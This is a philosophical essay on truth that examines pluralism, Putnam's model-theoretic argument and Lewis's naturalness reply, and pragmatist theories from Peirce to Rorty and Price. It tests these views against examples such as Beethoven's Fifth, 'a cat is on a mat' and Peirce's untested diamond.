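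Pluralists think that more than one property can count as truth. Crispin Wright argued in 1992 that a property counts as truth for a subject if it satisfies certain basic principles, such as that to assert something is to present it as true. The property might be correspondence for claims about rocks and what Wright calls superassertibility for claims about what is funny. A claim is superassertible if some available evidence supports it and would go on supporting it however much more we found out. Lynch's version of pluralism treats truth as a role that different properties can play. *Functional Pluralism* (2005), a discussion of Lynch's book *True to Life*, reports his view that truth in general is objective, normative, a worthy goal of inquiry, and valuable for its own sake.

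According to *Alethic Pluralism and the Role of Reference in the Metaphysics of Truth*, a claim's truth consists in correspondence if reference helps to explain why the claim is true. Otherwise its truth involves only coherence, which is a matter of how claims fit together. On this view, "Beethoven's Fifth has four movements" is true by correspondence if "Beethoven's Fifth" refers to a pattern and this helps to explain why the sentence is true. If not, the sentence might still be true because it coheres with the rest of what we say about music. What the name refers to would then determine how the sentence is true, but not whether it is true.

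Pluralists have trouble with claims that mix subjects. "Beethoven's Fifth has four movements and the Moon orbits the Earth" is true, but if its halves are true in different ways, we need to know in which way the whole is true. A pluralist can say that any "and" sentence is true when both halves are true, each in its own way. This doesn't help with "Beethoven's Fifth woke the baby", which can't be split into two claims. It connects a musical work with an infant, and it isn't clear whether it belongs with claims about art or claims about physical causes. Rephrasing it as "a performance of Beethoven's Fifth woke the baby" doesn't remove the reference to the work.

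Lynch could say that all truths share the general property of having some property that plays the truth role, and that valid arguments preserve this general property. Critics ask why the general property isn't simply truth, with the others as different ways of having it. If it were, Lynch's view would be close to that of Barnard and Horgan, for whom every truth is correct by the standards of its context. Their view handles the example of the baby more easily, because a single context can have standards that cover both symphonies and babies.

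### Whether this is still correspondence

Barnard and Horgan call their view a correspondence theory because truth still depends on the world. We can test this by keeping our standards fixed and considering different worlds. In a world where Beethoven left out the third movement, "Beethoven's Fifth has four movements" is false by our actual standards, assuming the name doesn't pick out an unchangeable pattern. So a sentence can be contingent even if it is true only by mediated correspondence.

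If the standards had been different and musicians had used the word "movement" for each stretch between silences, they would have said that the Fifth has three movements, but our sentence would still be true at their world.

A sentence's truth can depend on the world without the sentence literally corresponding to it. Whether "There is no rhinoceros here" is true depends on what is in the room, but no part of the room matches the sentence. In a mediated case, too, a sentence can be true even if nothing corresponds to its name or predicate, so "mediated correspondence" uses "correspondence" in a looser sense. If "Beethoven's Fifth has four movements" is true only in this way, it can't serve as an example of a contingent truth that literally corresponds to reality.

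The looser use fits some sentences better than others. For the sentence about the symphony, we can at least identify the events in Vienna that its truth depends on. Horgan puts pure mathematics at the far end of Lynch's spectrum, where the standards alone are enough to make a sentence true. "Two plus two is four" would then be true at every world because no difference between worlds could affect it, and it is hard to see what it would correspond to, even loosely.

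## "A cat is on a mat": too many ways to correspond

The worry about Beethoven's Fifth was that a name might pick out nothing. Hilary Putnam raised the opposite worry about "a cat is on a mat", which seems to correspond directly to reality because cats and mats exist and some cats are on mats. He argued that there are countless ways of pairing words with things that make our sentences true, and that realists can't explain why one of these pairings is the right one. If he is right, sentences correspond to reality so easily that saying so means very little.

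### Cats and cherries

Suppose someone claims that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" refers to trees. "A cat is on a mat" would still be true, because there are cherries on trees. But this person is wrong, because if every cat got off its mat, our sentence would be false, though there would still be cherries on trees. The two interpretations make the sentence true at different possible worlds.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam got round this by letting what the words pick out vary from world to world. He introduced the words "cat*" and "mat*" and defined them by cases. As Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, summarise the example, "cat*" applies to cherries in the first case, cats in the second and quarks in the third. "Mat*" works similarly:

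| What the world is like | Cats* are | Mats* are | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat* is on a mat*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true | true |
| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true | true |
| No cat is on a mat | quarks | quarks | false | false |

The third case only requires that no cat* is on a mat*. Quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, meet this requirement because they don't sit on one another, but other things would work too.

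The actual world belongs in the first row, so cats* are cherries and mats* are trees. Yet "a cat is on a mat" and "a cat* is on a mat*" have the same truth value in every possible world. If "cat" had meant *cat** and "mat" had meant *mat**, "a cat is on a mat" would have been true in exactly the same circumstances as it is now.

A sentence's truth values at every world don't settle what its words pick out, because a change in what one word picks out can cancel out a change in another. Similarly, if we know only that two numbers add up to ten, we still don't know what the numbers are, and learning the sums of other pairs doesn't help. Abbott and Hauser mention a similar effect in ordinary English. "Someone is buying a car" is true in just the same circumstances as "someone is selling a car", although buying isn't selling.

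### Reinterpreting a whole language

An obvious objection is that we also use "cat" in other sentences. "Some cats have whiskers" would be false if "cat" meant *cat** and the other words kept their meanings, because cherries don't have whiskers. Putnam answered by reinterpreting all the words together. In the appendix to his book, he set out to prove that this is possible for practically any language.

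The method is to shuffle the things in each world. Imagine a world that contains only a cat, a mat and a cherry, with the cat on the mat. Let the cherry take the place of the cat, the cat take the place of the mat, and the mat take the place of the cherry. The words then get new interpretations:

- "Cat" applies to the cherry.
- "Mat" applies to the cat.
- "Cherry" applies to the mat.
- "Is on" applies to the cherry and the cat, in that order, and to nothing else.

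"A cat is on a mat" is still true, because the cherry stands in the new relation to the cat. "No cherry is on a mat" is still true as well. Every other sentence keeps its truth value, since we have only changed which thing plays which part. If we do the same at every other world, every sentence keeps its truth value at every world.

### Any consistent theory

Shuffling doesn't turn any false sentences into true ones. An earlier argument of Putnam's, usually called the model-theoretic argument, threatens to do that as well. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, aimed it at what he called metaphysical realism, the view that a theory could pass every test we might ever apply and still be false. We might all be brains in a vat, for example, with only the illusion of living among cats and trees. His argument goes roughly like this:

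1. Let T be an ideal theory. It is consistent, simple and elegant, and as far as anyone can tell, it predicts every observation correctly.
2. Since T is consistent, it has a model. That is, there is some collection of things, perhaps numbers, to which we could assign T's words so that all its sentences come out true.
3. If the world contains the same number of things as the model, we can pair them off one for one.
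4. We can then let each of T's words refer to the partners of the things it referred to in the model.
5. On this assignment, T is true of the world.

A realist will say that T could still be false, because this assignment isn't the intended one. Putnam asked what "intended" could mean, since the assignment agrees with all our observations and makes the best possible theory true.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, pointed out that the argument works for any consistent theory, not just an ideal one. Some nineteenth-century astronomers believed in Vulcan, a planet closer to the Sun than Mercury. There is no such planet, but "Vulcan is a planet that is closer to the Sun than Mercury is" comes out true if "Vulcan" names the Eiffel Tower, "the Sun" names the Louvre, "Mercury" names the Statue of Liberty and "planet" applies to famous landmarks. If any assignment will do, a consistent theory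 can be wrong only about how many things there are. Lewis considered this incredible and concluded that something must be wrong with the argument.

The mathematician Max Newman had used similar reasoning in 1928 against Russell, who thought that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection with enough members has whatever structure we like, because we can always find relations that arrange its members in that way. So anyone who thinks of correspondence as shared structure must also require that the parts of a sentence be matched with the things the words stand for, because it isn't enough that *some* way of matching them with things preserves their arrangement. Barnard and Horgan's conditions for direct correspondence include this requirement, but they don't explain how a word comes to stand for one thing rather than another.

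As Abbott and Hauser note, Putnam meant the argument as a reductio. He thought metaphysical realists were committed to the absurd result that "cat" might refer to cherries, so their view must be wrong.

### "Just more theory"

Most people first respond that "cat" refers to cats because of how we came to use it. Cats, not cherries, were around when we learned the word, and cats still cause us to say it.

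Putnam answered that explaining what "causes" refers to is as hard as explaining what "cat" refers to. When we reinterpret a whole language, we reinterpret "causes" too. "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" then remains true, because cherries, which "cats" now refers to, stand in the relation that "cause" now refers to. In 1980 he wrote that adding a causal theory of reference to our other theories is "just adding more theory".

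Lewis replied, as Michael Devitt had, that this confuses a constraint with a statement of it. According to the causal theorist, "cat" refers to whatever causes our uses of it in the right way, not to whatever makes the causal theory true. Similarly, reinterpreting the word "gravity" in every physics textbook wouldn't stop apples from falling.

Lewis also explained why Putnam's answer can seem so strong. Whenever a realist describes what ties words to things, a sceptic can ask what ties the words of *that* description to things. The realist can never win under these rules, but the description may still be correct, and its words may refer in the way it describes. Lewis suspected that Putnam was relying on the idea that only our own decisions could give words their reference. If so, any constraint on reference would be our own stipulation, and therefore part of our theory. But Lewis denied that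 what we say and think is enough to settle what we refer to.

Putnam thought his argument didn't apply to the view that the mind has some mysterious power to grasp things directly, though he considered that view unscientific. Lewis found this puzzling. If holding a cat in our hands doesn't help us refer to it, it is hard to see why grasping it with a sixth sense would.

Lewis's distinction seems right, but it only shows that a causal theory could be true. One still has to say which causes determine what a word refers to. The light a cat reflects and the visible side of the cat also cause people to say "cat", but the word doesn't refer to either.

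### Natural properties

Lewis didn't think causes alone were the answer. He thought words often get their reference from descriptions. If a detective says that Jack the Ripper committed certain murders, "Jack the Ripper" refers to the person who committed them, if there is one. This works because "murder" and the detective's other words already refer to something. If we tried to give all our words their reference this way at once, they would refer to whatever made our total theory true, and Putnam's argument would apply. So Lewis needed a further constraint, and he took one that G. H. Merrill, who wasn't a realist, had suggested to realists.

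According to this proposal, the world itself makes some interpretations better than others. Some classes of things, such as electrons, have members that really are alike. Most are miscellaneous, like the class that contains one sparrow, the ink in a certain sentence and Lewis's left shoe. Lewis thought that this was a matter of degree. The most natural properties are those that physics discovers, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of these. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, metal things a more natural class than green things, and green things a more natural class than grue things. (Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then.)

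For Lewis, the correct interpretation of a language best balances making people's beliefs true with giving their words natural things to refer to. A definition of "cat" in terms of particles would be extremely long, but a definition of "cat*" would be even longer because it would have to cover cats, mats, cherries, trees and quarks. Cats are therefore the more natural candidate, and "cat" refers to them. Likewise, if "the Sun" named the Louvre, our other words would need very contrived interpretations to make all our other beliefs about the Sun true.

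In the actual world, cats* are cherries, and cherries are about as natural a class as cats. Lewis's reply to Putnam's example therefore depends on what "cat*" applies to in other possible worlds, where cats* are sometimes cats and sometimes quarks.

One might also object that someone who had grown up using "cat*" and similar words could define "cat" by cases, and would think that *our* word was the contrived one. Goodman made much the same point about "grue". This would be a good objection if naturalness depended on which words we started with, but Lewis measures it from the properties that physics discovers. He accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. Quine had asked whether a foreign word that seems to mean "rabbit" might refer to the attached parts of rabbits instead, and Lewis thought that these were hardly less natural than rabbits. But being unsure whether we are talking about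 rabbits or their parts is much less worrying than being unable to rule out that we are talking about cherries.

Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that physicists claim to discover which properties are important, so anyone who takes physics at face value should expect some properties to be important.

A harder question is why naturalness should have anything to do with reference. Suppose a relation, reference*, balances the same sorts of considerations as Lewis's but ranks being a cat* above being a cat. "Cat" then refers to cats but refers* to cherries. Lewis would say that only the first relation is reference. But if some people cared about reference* instead, it isn't clear what they would be missing. They wouldn't even run into practical difficulties. If reference and reference* give every sentence the same truth value at every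 world, people who act on "there is a cat on the mat" will be equally successful either way.

Shamik Dasgupta raised a related problem in 2018. Believers in natural properties usually think a good theory should describe the world in terms of them, so physicists who used words like "grue" would be missing something even if everything they said were true. Dasgupta asked what makes natural properties worth describing, and found no satisfactory answer. Calling them "elite" doesn't help, because a name doesn't give a thing the qualities it suggests, as Lewis himself had pointed out about one of Armstrong's theories.

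This is a serious problem for Lewis's reply, because it leaves him unable to explain why truth matters more than its rivals. But it doesn't show that "cat" refers to cherries. If both relations exist, "cat" bears one to cats and the other to cherries, and realists can accept both facts.

### Starting with words

Putnam and Lewis both begin with whole theories and then ask what the words in them must refer to. Graham Moore (2022), in *Metasemantics, Moderate Inflationism, and Correspondence Truth*, argues that this is the wrong order. If someone points at a building and says "that's a lighthouse", what "that" refers to depends on what they see and intend to point out, not on whether the sentence is true. If the building is a water tower, the speaker has referred to the water tower and said something false about it. On this view, words have reference before sentences have truth conditions,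 so it doesn't matter that truth conditions alone would allow countless interpretations.

Davidson held the opposite view. He thought evidence about what people mean always concerns whole sentences, and he accepted that different assignments of reference could fit all of it equally well. He concluded that "we don't need the concept of reference". Moore, drawing on work by Kathrin Glüer, describes how Davidson could avoid the strangest assignments. Imagine an alien who applies one word to a tree, a shoe, a clock and an animal, with no pattern we can detect. We could interpret everything the alien says as true by listing the things it applies the word to, but we still wouldn't understand the word. An interpretation should therefore group things in ways we can recognise as similar. This would exclude most shuffled interpretations without appealing to natural properties, but what a word means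 would then depend partly on who is interpreting it.

Moore's approach is more promising for "a cat is on a mat", because we can see cats and point at them. It also gives us a reason to care more about reference than about reference*. When a vet asks which cat is ill, we look at a particular cat, and we want the vet to treat that one.

### Internal realism

Putnam responded to his argument by giving up metaphysical realism for what he called internal realism. He still thought science could explain how speakers are connected to their surroundings, and that this connection partly explains why using language helps people get what they want. But he no longer thought an ideal theory could be false. Following Michael Dummett, he held that we understand a sentence by knowing what would verify it, rather than by knowing which piece of the world each word refers to. On this view, "'Cow' refers to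 cows" is a tautology, and there is no further question about which relation reference is.

Lewis objected that Putnam's argument doesn't support traditional anti-realism, which says that there is no world apart from our ideas of it, or that we can't describe it. If the argument worked, there would still be a world full of things, but our words would refer to them in so many ways that it would be too easy to describe the world truly.

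The argument also seems to work against internal realism, because we can reinterpret the word "verify" along with the rest. If realists have to explain what ties "causes" to causation, internal realists should have to explain what ties "verify" to verification. Putnam saw a version of this problem. He warned that if we gave sentences about our own experiences ordinary truth conditions, he could repeat his argument for them, because a person's past experiences are as much outside their present thoughts as cows are. His solution was to apply verification at every level, so that we understand even sentences about verification by knowing what would verify them.

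This avoids the question, but only by using "verify" without explaining what connects that word to anything. If that is legitimate, a metaphysical realist can use "refers" and "causes" in the same way. If it isn't, both views have a problem. Either way, the argument gives us no reason to prefer internal realism.

Putnam later abandoned internal realism. According to *Putnam's Conception of Truth*, he adopted a "natural realism" that he combined with pluralism about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* reports that by 2015 he had also rejected the model-theoretic argument.

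### Do necessary truths escape?

Putnam's argument applies to necessary truths such as "water is H2O" as well as to contingent ones, so it doesn't support the necessity thesis. We can shuffle the things at every world so that "water" refers to something else, and reinterpret "H2O" to match. The same replies are available as for "a cat is on a mat", since water causes us to say "water" and has a fairly natural composition.

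Arithmetic is more vulnerable to this problem. Suppose that each numeral names twice its usual number, so that "two" names four, "three" names six and "four" names eight. "Two plus two is four" is still true, because four plus four is eight, and so is "Three is greater than two". To keep the rest of arithmetic true, we let "number" apply only to even numbers and let "times" mean half the ordinary product. "Two times three is six" then means that half of four times six is twelve, which is true.

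A causal theory can't rule this out if numbers don't cause anything. Naturalness may help a little, since the new meaning of "times" is more complicated than the old one, but it is unlikely to settle whether numbers are Zermelo's sets or von Neumann's. Many people would say the choice doesn't matter, because only the pattern of the numbers matters in arithmetic. That is a reasonable view of numbers, though not of cats and cherries. But if "two" doesn't pick out any one thing, "two plus two is four" fails the first condition for direct correspondence.

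In *Models and Reality* (1980), Putnam raised a similar problem about sets. Set theory implies that some infinite collections are uncountable, meaning that no endless list could include all their members. But by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, if the usual axioms of set theory have a model, they have one with only countably many things in it. The axioms are true of that model because it lacks the lists that would show its "uncountable" collections to be countable. So the axioms alone can't ensure that "uncountable" means uncountable. Some mathematicians reply that they intend a stronger logic, in which "every collection" really covers every collection. Putnam could call this just more theory, but they can answer, as Lewis did, that they are explaining how to interpret the axioms, not adding new ones. The stronger logic rules out the countable model but not the doubled numbers, which have exactly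 the same structure as the ordinary ones.

Some truths do escape the shuffling. The relation of being the same thing as holds between each thing and itself and between no two different things, and this is still so however we rearrange them. Barr, in *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's*, reports that Edward Keenan used this to show that Putnam's theorem is false as stated. If a world contains just two things and "is the same thing as" is the only predicate, there is no second interpretation that keeps every sentence's truth value. Barr proves that there is one if the world contains infinitely many things. We can sort them into infinitely many groups, each with infinitely many members, and let "is the same thing as" apply to any two members of the same group. No sentence in that simple language would reveal the difference. But most logicians count "is the same thing as" among the logical words,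 along with "not" and "every", and hold its meaning fixed. (Lewis mentions Robert Farrell's complaint that Putnam had no right to treat logical words as special.)

If we hold the meanings of logical words fixed, reinterpretation can't affect sentences that contain only those words, such as "Everything is the same thing as itself." Sher's law about two Fs and two Gs is nearly as safe, because it holds whatever "F" and "G" mean. So "two plus two is four" is safe too if it represents such a law, as she thinks, but not if "two" and "four" are just names of numbers. "There are at least three things" also contains only logical words, and it is contingent if there could have been fewer.

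## "This diamond is hard": the pragmatists' account of truth

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Charles Sanders Peirce, the American scientist and logician who founded pragmatism, imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, so nothing ever presses or scrapes against it. He asked whether it would be false to call this diamond soft. "This diamond is hard" has the same form as "Theaetetus is sitting", and it is contingent, if only because the diamond might never have formed. But anyone could see Theaetetus sitting, whereas a soft stone in the same cushion would have behaved just as this diamond did.

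Peirce's rule for making concepts clear was to consider what effects with practical bearings we take a thing to have. He held that our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the thing. To call something heavy is to say that it will fall if nothing holds it up, and to call it hard is to say that many other substances won't scratch it. He even thought that if Catholics and Protestants agree about all the effects of communion wine on the senses, they only imagine that they disagree about whether it is blood.

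By this rule, there seems to be nothing to disagree about in the diamond's case. Peirce said we could describe all hard things as soft until something touches them, and that this would be clumsy but not false. He thought that what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is a question about how best to arrange the facts, not a question of fact.

By 1905 Peirce had changed his mind, and in *Issues of Pragmaticism* he held that the diamond was hard because it would have resisted if something had tried to scratch it. A diamond's hardness is connected with its composition, its crystal form and the way it bends light, and he thought this connection was real even in a diamond that nobody tests. He now insisted that some possibilities are real whether or not anything ever realises them.

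This is a better account of diamonds. A toolmaker choosing a stone for a drill wants to know what it would do under pressure, and treats that as something to discover. But it also brings pragmatism much closer to the correspondence theory. If the diamond really had the property that it would resist scratching, then "this diamond is hard" meets the three conditions for direct correspondence. We count a rigid arrangement of carbon atoms as hardness only because things that have it would resist scratching, so identifying hardness with that arrangement, which the diamond had all along, still relies on real possibilities.

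### The opinion that inquiry would settle on

Peirce applied his rule to truth as well. He noted that scientists had measured the speed of light in different ways, some from the moons of Jupiter and others with equipment on Earth. Their results differed at first but converged as each method improved. He concluded that the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that the real is whatever that opinion represents. By "fated" he meant only that the agreement is sure to happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), he later put less weight on fate and unanimity, and described truth as what scientific belief would approach if investigation went on forever.

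This seems to make reality depend on what people think, although Peirce defined the real as what is independent of what anybody thinks. He answered that reality is independent of what you or I or any finite number of people think, but not of thought in general. The whole human race might believe something false for as long as it lasted. If another species later took up the question and investigated for long enough, it would still arrive at the truth.

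That allows for error on a huge scale, but it doesn't settle whether truth explains agreement or the reverse. As with the formula for water, the obvious explanation is that investigators agree because their methods got it right. If light had its speed *because* investigators were going to agree on it, we would need some other explanation of their agreement. Peirce's remark that "a force outside of themselves" carries investigators to the same conclusion fits the obvious explanation better.

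Peirce called the correspondence theory "nominally" correct but useless, because it doesn't tell anyone how to inquire or why true beliefs are worth having. But he denied that truth could be something we can't define at all in terms of doubt and belief. His complaint about uselessness is fair, but many correct definitions have the same limitation. For example, defining diamond as a crystalline form of carbon is little help to someone who wants to cut one.

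### Ideas that lead somewhere

William James made pragmatism famous with his lectures of 1907. One of his examples is a person lost in the woods who finds what looks like a cow path and thinks there is a house at the end of it. If they follow the path and reach the house, the idea has led them to the reality it was about. James accepted that true ideas agree with reality, but thought that agreement consists in this kind of successful leading. He denied that there is a further relation of matching, in place before anyone takes a step, that explains why the idea works. In his view, truth "happens to an idea" when events verify it. He also held that "it is useful because it is true" and "it is true because it is useful" mean the same thing.

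Russell and Arthur Lovejoy objected that some false beliefs are useful and some true ones are useless. The textbook formula for a pendulum's period is false but useful. Falsely believing that a gun is loaded is also useful if it makes someone handle the gun more carefully. James said he meant useful in the long run and on the whole. Russell replied that it is often harder to find out whether a belief is useful than whether it is true. The person in the woods can find out whether there is a house by walking to the end of the path, but working out whether the belief did them good on the whole could take the rest of their life.

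James knew that people never check most of what they believe. He compared unchecked beliefs to banknotes, which people accept because somebody could cash them. Once the diamond has burned, nobody can check "this diamond is hard". James could say that somebody *could have* tested the diamond, but then the sentence's truth would depend on an unrealised possibility, as it did for Peirce in 1905.

John Dewey preferred to speak of "warranted assertibility", which a claim gains when a well-conducted inquiry supports it. He thought that a proposition is only a working hypothesis before an inquiry, neither true nor false. On this view, "this diamond is hard" could be true only if an inquiry had settled it, perhaps through tests on other diamonds. Dewey rejected the idea of an unverifiable relation between propositions and how things "really are". But he claimed that only his own view deserved the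 name "correspondence theory", because a solution answers a problem as a key answers a lock.

But warrant depends on the available evidence, and truth doesn't seem to. A chemist who had read Dalton in 1808 might have had enough evidence to assert that water was HO. Chemists later had enough evidence to deny it, but the composition of water had not changed. Quine complained that Dewey was just avoiding the word "true" and making do with warranted belief.

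### Rorty and Price on representation

Peirce, James and Dewey all kept some place for agreement with reality, but Richard Rorty rejected the idea of the mind as a mirror of nature and denied that sentences represent the world at all. He accepted that the world exists and causes our beliefs, but thought that only other beliefs can justify a belief. In 1979 he described truth as "what our peers will, ceteris paribus, let us get away with saying".

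Rorty later admitted that the phrase was provocative, and recognised that we also use "true" to give warnings, as in "what you said is justified, but it might not be true". This is hard to explain if truth is what our peers accept, since they may already have accepted the claim. Rorty took the warning to mean that a better-informed audience might reject it. But if such an audience rejected the claim that the diamond is hard, we would expect them to do so because of something they knew about the diamond.

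Voparil (2026) credits the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg with persuading Rorty in 2000 to revise his long-held views on realism. Rorty then conceded that true statements get things right, but he still rejected defining truth as accurate representation of reality's intrinsic nature.

Huw Price thinks that philosophers have used the word "representation" for two things. One is tracking the environment, as a fuel gauge does when its needle moves with the level in the tank. The other is playing a role in inference, which a claim does if people can give reasons for it, draw conclusions from it and contradict it. A toolmaker's belief that a diamond is hard does both, because it depends on how the stone behaves in tests and implies that the stone will scratch glass. Claims about what is possible or right may play only the inferential role, yet we still call them true or false. So Price denies that truth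 consists in tracking, though he doesn't deny that some beliefs track things.

If correspondence were the same as tracking, this would be a good argument for the contingency thesis. A gauge tracks the level in a tank because the needle would have been somewhere else if the level had been different. Two plus two could not have been anything other than four, so nothing can track it in this sense. But a gauge stuck at "full" still gives the right reading when the tank is full, and a lucky guess that the diamond is hard can be true. Direct correspondence only requires the diamond to be hard, whether or not the speaker's belief would have changed if it weren't.

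### Comparing models with models

Kaspers (2022), in *Alethic pluralism for pragmatists*, draws on Douglas McDermid's finding that virtually all major pragmatists make some version of one objection. It is pointless to aim at correspondence, they say, because we can't step outside our beliefs and compare them with the world. An essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* (2015), gives a clear version of this argument:

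1. To find out whether a model corresponds to reality, we would have to compare the two.
2. We have access to reality only through models, including the ones our brains build when we look at things.
3. So whenever we seem to compare a model with reality, we are really comparing it with another model.
4. So truth isn't correspondence between models and reality.

Suppose someone says that a portrait has a scar on the left cheek but in reality the scar is on the right. They are comparing the portrait with what they see. In a study of colour perception, however, researchers might say that two patches look the same but in reality are different, and by "reality" they mean what their instruments show.

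The essay argues that the world can cause our models without those models corresponding to it. The Sun helped to cause Ptolemy's beliefs about its motion, for example, but those beliefs were wrong. The essay also rejects the view that truth is agreement among models, because a person hallucinating in a void could have models that agreed perfectly. It concludes that if anything deserves to be called truth, it is practical success, since the world can make our plans fail.

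The third step overstates what follows from the second. A driver who looks in a mirror learns about the road behind, not just about the mirror. As one commenter on the essay pointed out, if what we see matches the world and a theory matches what we see, then the theory can match the world too, even if we can't be sure that what we see matches the world.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third in any case, because what truth is and how we check it are different questions. Another commenter noted that a definition of truth can be correct even if it never lets us prove anything true. Unsolved murders aren't a reason to reject the definition of "murderer". The argument also applies to practical success, because we have to observe the result of a plan to find out whether it worked, and by the second step that only gives us another model.

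Gordon Seidoh Worley's *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* (2022), another LessWrong post, criticises the popular comparison of beliefs to a map and reality to the territory. Worley mainly objects that the comparison forces us to assume a territory exists before we have any standard for deciding what is true. Worley proposes that beliefs are true to the extent that they predict what we experience, which assumes less.

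A commenter replied with an example from the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid switches on or off at every step according to fixed rules. A large enough grid can contain a working computer, and perhaps thinking beings. If one of these beings said that there is a complete list of which squares are on at each step, it would be right, even though it could never write out the list. Worley answered that the being has only inferred that the list exists, and should treat this as a hypothesis, not as a foundation for other beliefs. This is reasonable advice about how to reason, but the hypothesis is true because of the squares, not because of anything the being experiences.

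Worley's proposal also has difficulty with Peirce's diamond. Nobody's experience would have been different if the cushion had contained a soft stone, so "this diamond is hard" predicts nothing that anyone experienced. Worley could count the experiences that people *would* have had if they had tested the diamond, but this again relies on real possibilities.

### Lost facts about the past

We can test a definition of truth by applying it to different possible worlds. Imagine two worlds that differ only in whether a certain dinosaur crossed a river one morning, and suppose every trace of the difference has since disappeared. "The dinosaur crossed the river" is true at one world and false at the other. But people who began to investigate now would get the same results at both worlds, however long they continued. If truth is the opinion they would settle on, the sentence can't be true at one world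 and false at the other.

Peirce anticipated this kind of objection in 1878. He replied that we can never be sure a question is beyond us, since a few years earlier nobody would have expected to find out what stars are made of. That is a good reason not to give up on a question about the past, but it doesn't help with the two worlds, because they are alike in everything that investigators could still discover. Peirce also said that the existence of unseen gems at the bottom of the sea, like the diamond's hardness, is largely a matter of how we arrange our language. This is hard to believe about gems, and even harder about whether an animal crossed a river.

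The later Peirce could say that someone watching the river that morning would have known whether the dinosaur crossed. This gives the right answer for both worlds. But in the first world, a watcher would have seen the dinosaur cross because it did cross, so what happened explains what the watcher would have believed.

### Plantinga's objection

In 1982 Alvin Plantinga argued that if truth is what ideal inquirers would believe, then ideal inquiry must actually be taking place. His argument applies to Putnam's internal realism, which identified truth with what people would have warrant to assert under ideal conditions, as well as to definitions like Peirce's. Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, set it out in thirteen steps, which we can shorten as follows:

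1. Necessarily, a claim is true if and only if inquirers would believe it if ideal inquiry were taking place.
2. Take any world where ideal inquiry is taking place. It is true there that ideal inquiry is taking place, so by the definition the inquirers there believe that it is.
3. So at any world, if ideal inquiry *were* taking place, the inquirers would believe that it was.
4. So by the definition, it is true at every world that ideal inquiry is taking place.

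In symbols, let Q mean that ideal inquiry is taking place and let Bp mean that the inquirers believe p. If □→ stands for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …", the definition is

□(p ↔ (Q □→ Bp))

and putting Q in place of p leads to □Q.

This would mean that ideal inquiry takes place even in a world containing only rocks. Plantinga accepted that there must always be an ideal inquirer, because he believes in God. The philosophy blog exapologist (2009) quotes his conclusion that propositions have the essential property of "being true if and only if believed by God". People who think a world of only rocks is possible will conclude instead that the definition is wrong.

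Brogaard and Salerno reply that the definition is ambiguous. It could mean that one ideal situation is suitable for judging every claim, or that each claim has its own ideal situation. For example, to judge whether a diamond is hard, we need something to scratch it with but not a telescope. The second reading is more plausible, because it is difficult to imagine human beings in a position to judge everything, but Plantinga's argument as it stands needs the first.

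Crispin Wright answered that the second reading is safe only if the ideal situation for judging a claim is never also the ideal situation for judging whether *that* situation obtains. Brogaard and Salerno think the difficulty is greater, because the argument works for any claim that has to be true in the ideal situation for judging it. "There is at least one inquirer" seems to be such a claim. Anyone in a good position to judge it must be an inquirer, so anyone in the ideal situation would correctly believe it. The definition then makes it true at every world, including the one with only rocks.

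Brogaard and Salerno see this as an example of the "conditional fallacy", which is to define how things are by how they would be in other circumstances, when those circumstances might change the thing being defined. Peirce's later account of hardness has a similar problem. A strange diamond might be hard until something touched it and then instantly turn soft, so it would be hard while untouched even though it wouldn't resist scratching. Brogaard and Salerno conclude that no definition of truth in terms of what inquirers would believe can avoid the fallacy without a radical change to logic. Direct correspondence gives the right result more simply. Nothing at the world of rocks has the property of being an inquirer, so "there is at least one inquirer" is false there.

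Cheryl Misak, a recent follower of Peirce, avoids the objection by not defining truth. She says that when people call a belief true, they commit themselves to the claim that it would stand up to reasons and evidence. A correspondence theorist can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of what makes a statement true from the questions of how we recognise truths and what we are doing when we call something true. It describes pragmatists as much more convincing on the last two.

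Susan Haack points out that the classical pragmatists wouldn't have accepted this separation, because they thought that the meaning of a word lies in how we use and apply it. For Peirce in 1878, the scratch test gave the meaning of "hard" as well as a way of finding out whether something was hard. The untested diamond is a good reason to keep the meaning and the test apart, and Peirce's later view of it comes close to doing so.

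### Whether correspondence is worth wanting

Even if truth is correspondence, Peirce may have been right that this makes no difference to anyone's inquiries. But Price argues that we need a standard beyond sincerity and good evidence. He imagines a community without one. If two of its members disagree but both are sincere and have good evidence, neither has done anything wrong, and they have no reason to argue. People who care about truth do have a reason to argue when they disagree, because they know that at least one of them is mistaken.

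Kaspers thinks the standard should sometimes be correspondence itself. Suppose two scientists have incompatible theories that have done equally well in every test so far. If truth is correspondence, at most one theory is true, so a scientist with no evidence favouring either should be at most 50% confident in their own. But if a theory is true whenever it is fully adequate in practice, both theories could be true, and the scientist could be 90% confident in each. Learning of a successful rival would then be no reason to become less confident. Kaspers argues that this encourages stubbornness, which is a vice in science but not necessarily in matters of taste.

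He concludes that pragmatists should accept correspondence for science and keep a pragmatist account of truth for other subjects. They can't dismiss correspondence as a useful fiction, he says, because pragmatists can't consistently admit that a belief is useful and deny that it is correct. This argument is persuasive against James but less so against Peirce, who could say that a useful belief might still fail under further inquiry. Peirce also thought that inquirers must assume that one of two rival theories will eventually turn out to be worse, an assumption Kaspers finds implausible. Still, his example shows that believing in correspondence can make a practical difference, which many pragmatists have denied.

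Putnam's later natural realism was a similar compromise. He accepted that true empirical statements correspond to states of affairs that obtain, and left open whether other truths do. This resembles the contingency thesis but differs from it, because "water is H2O" is empirical and may be necessary.

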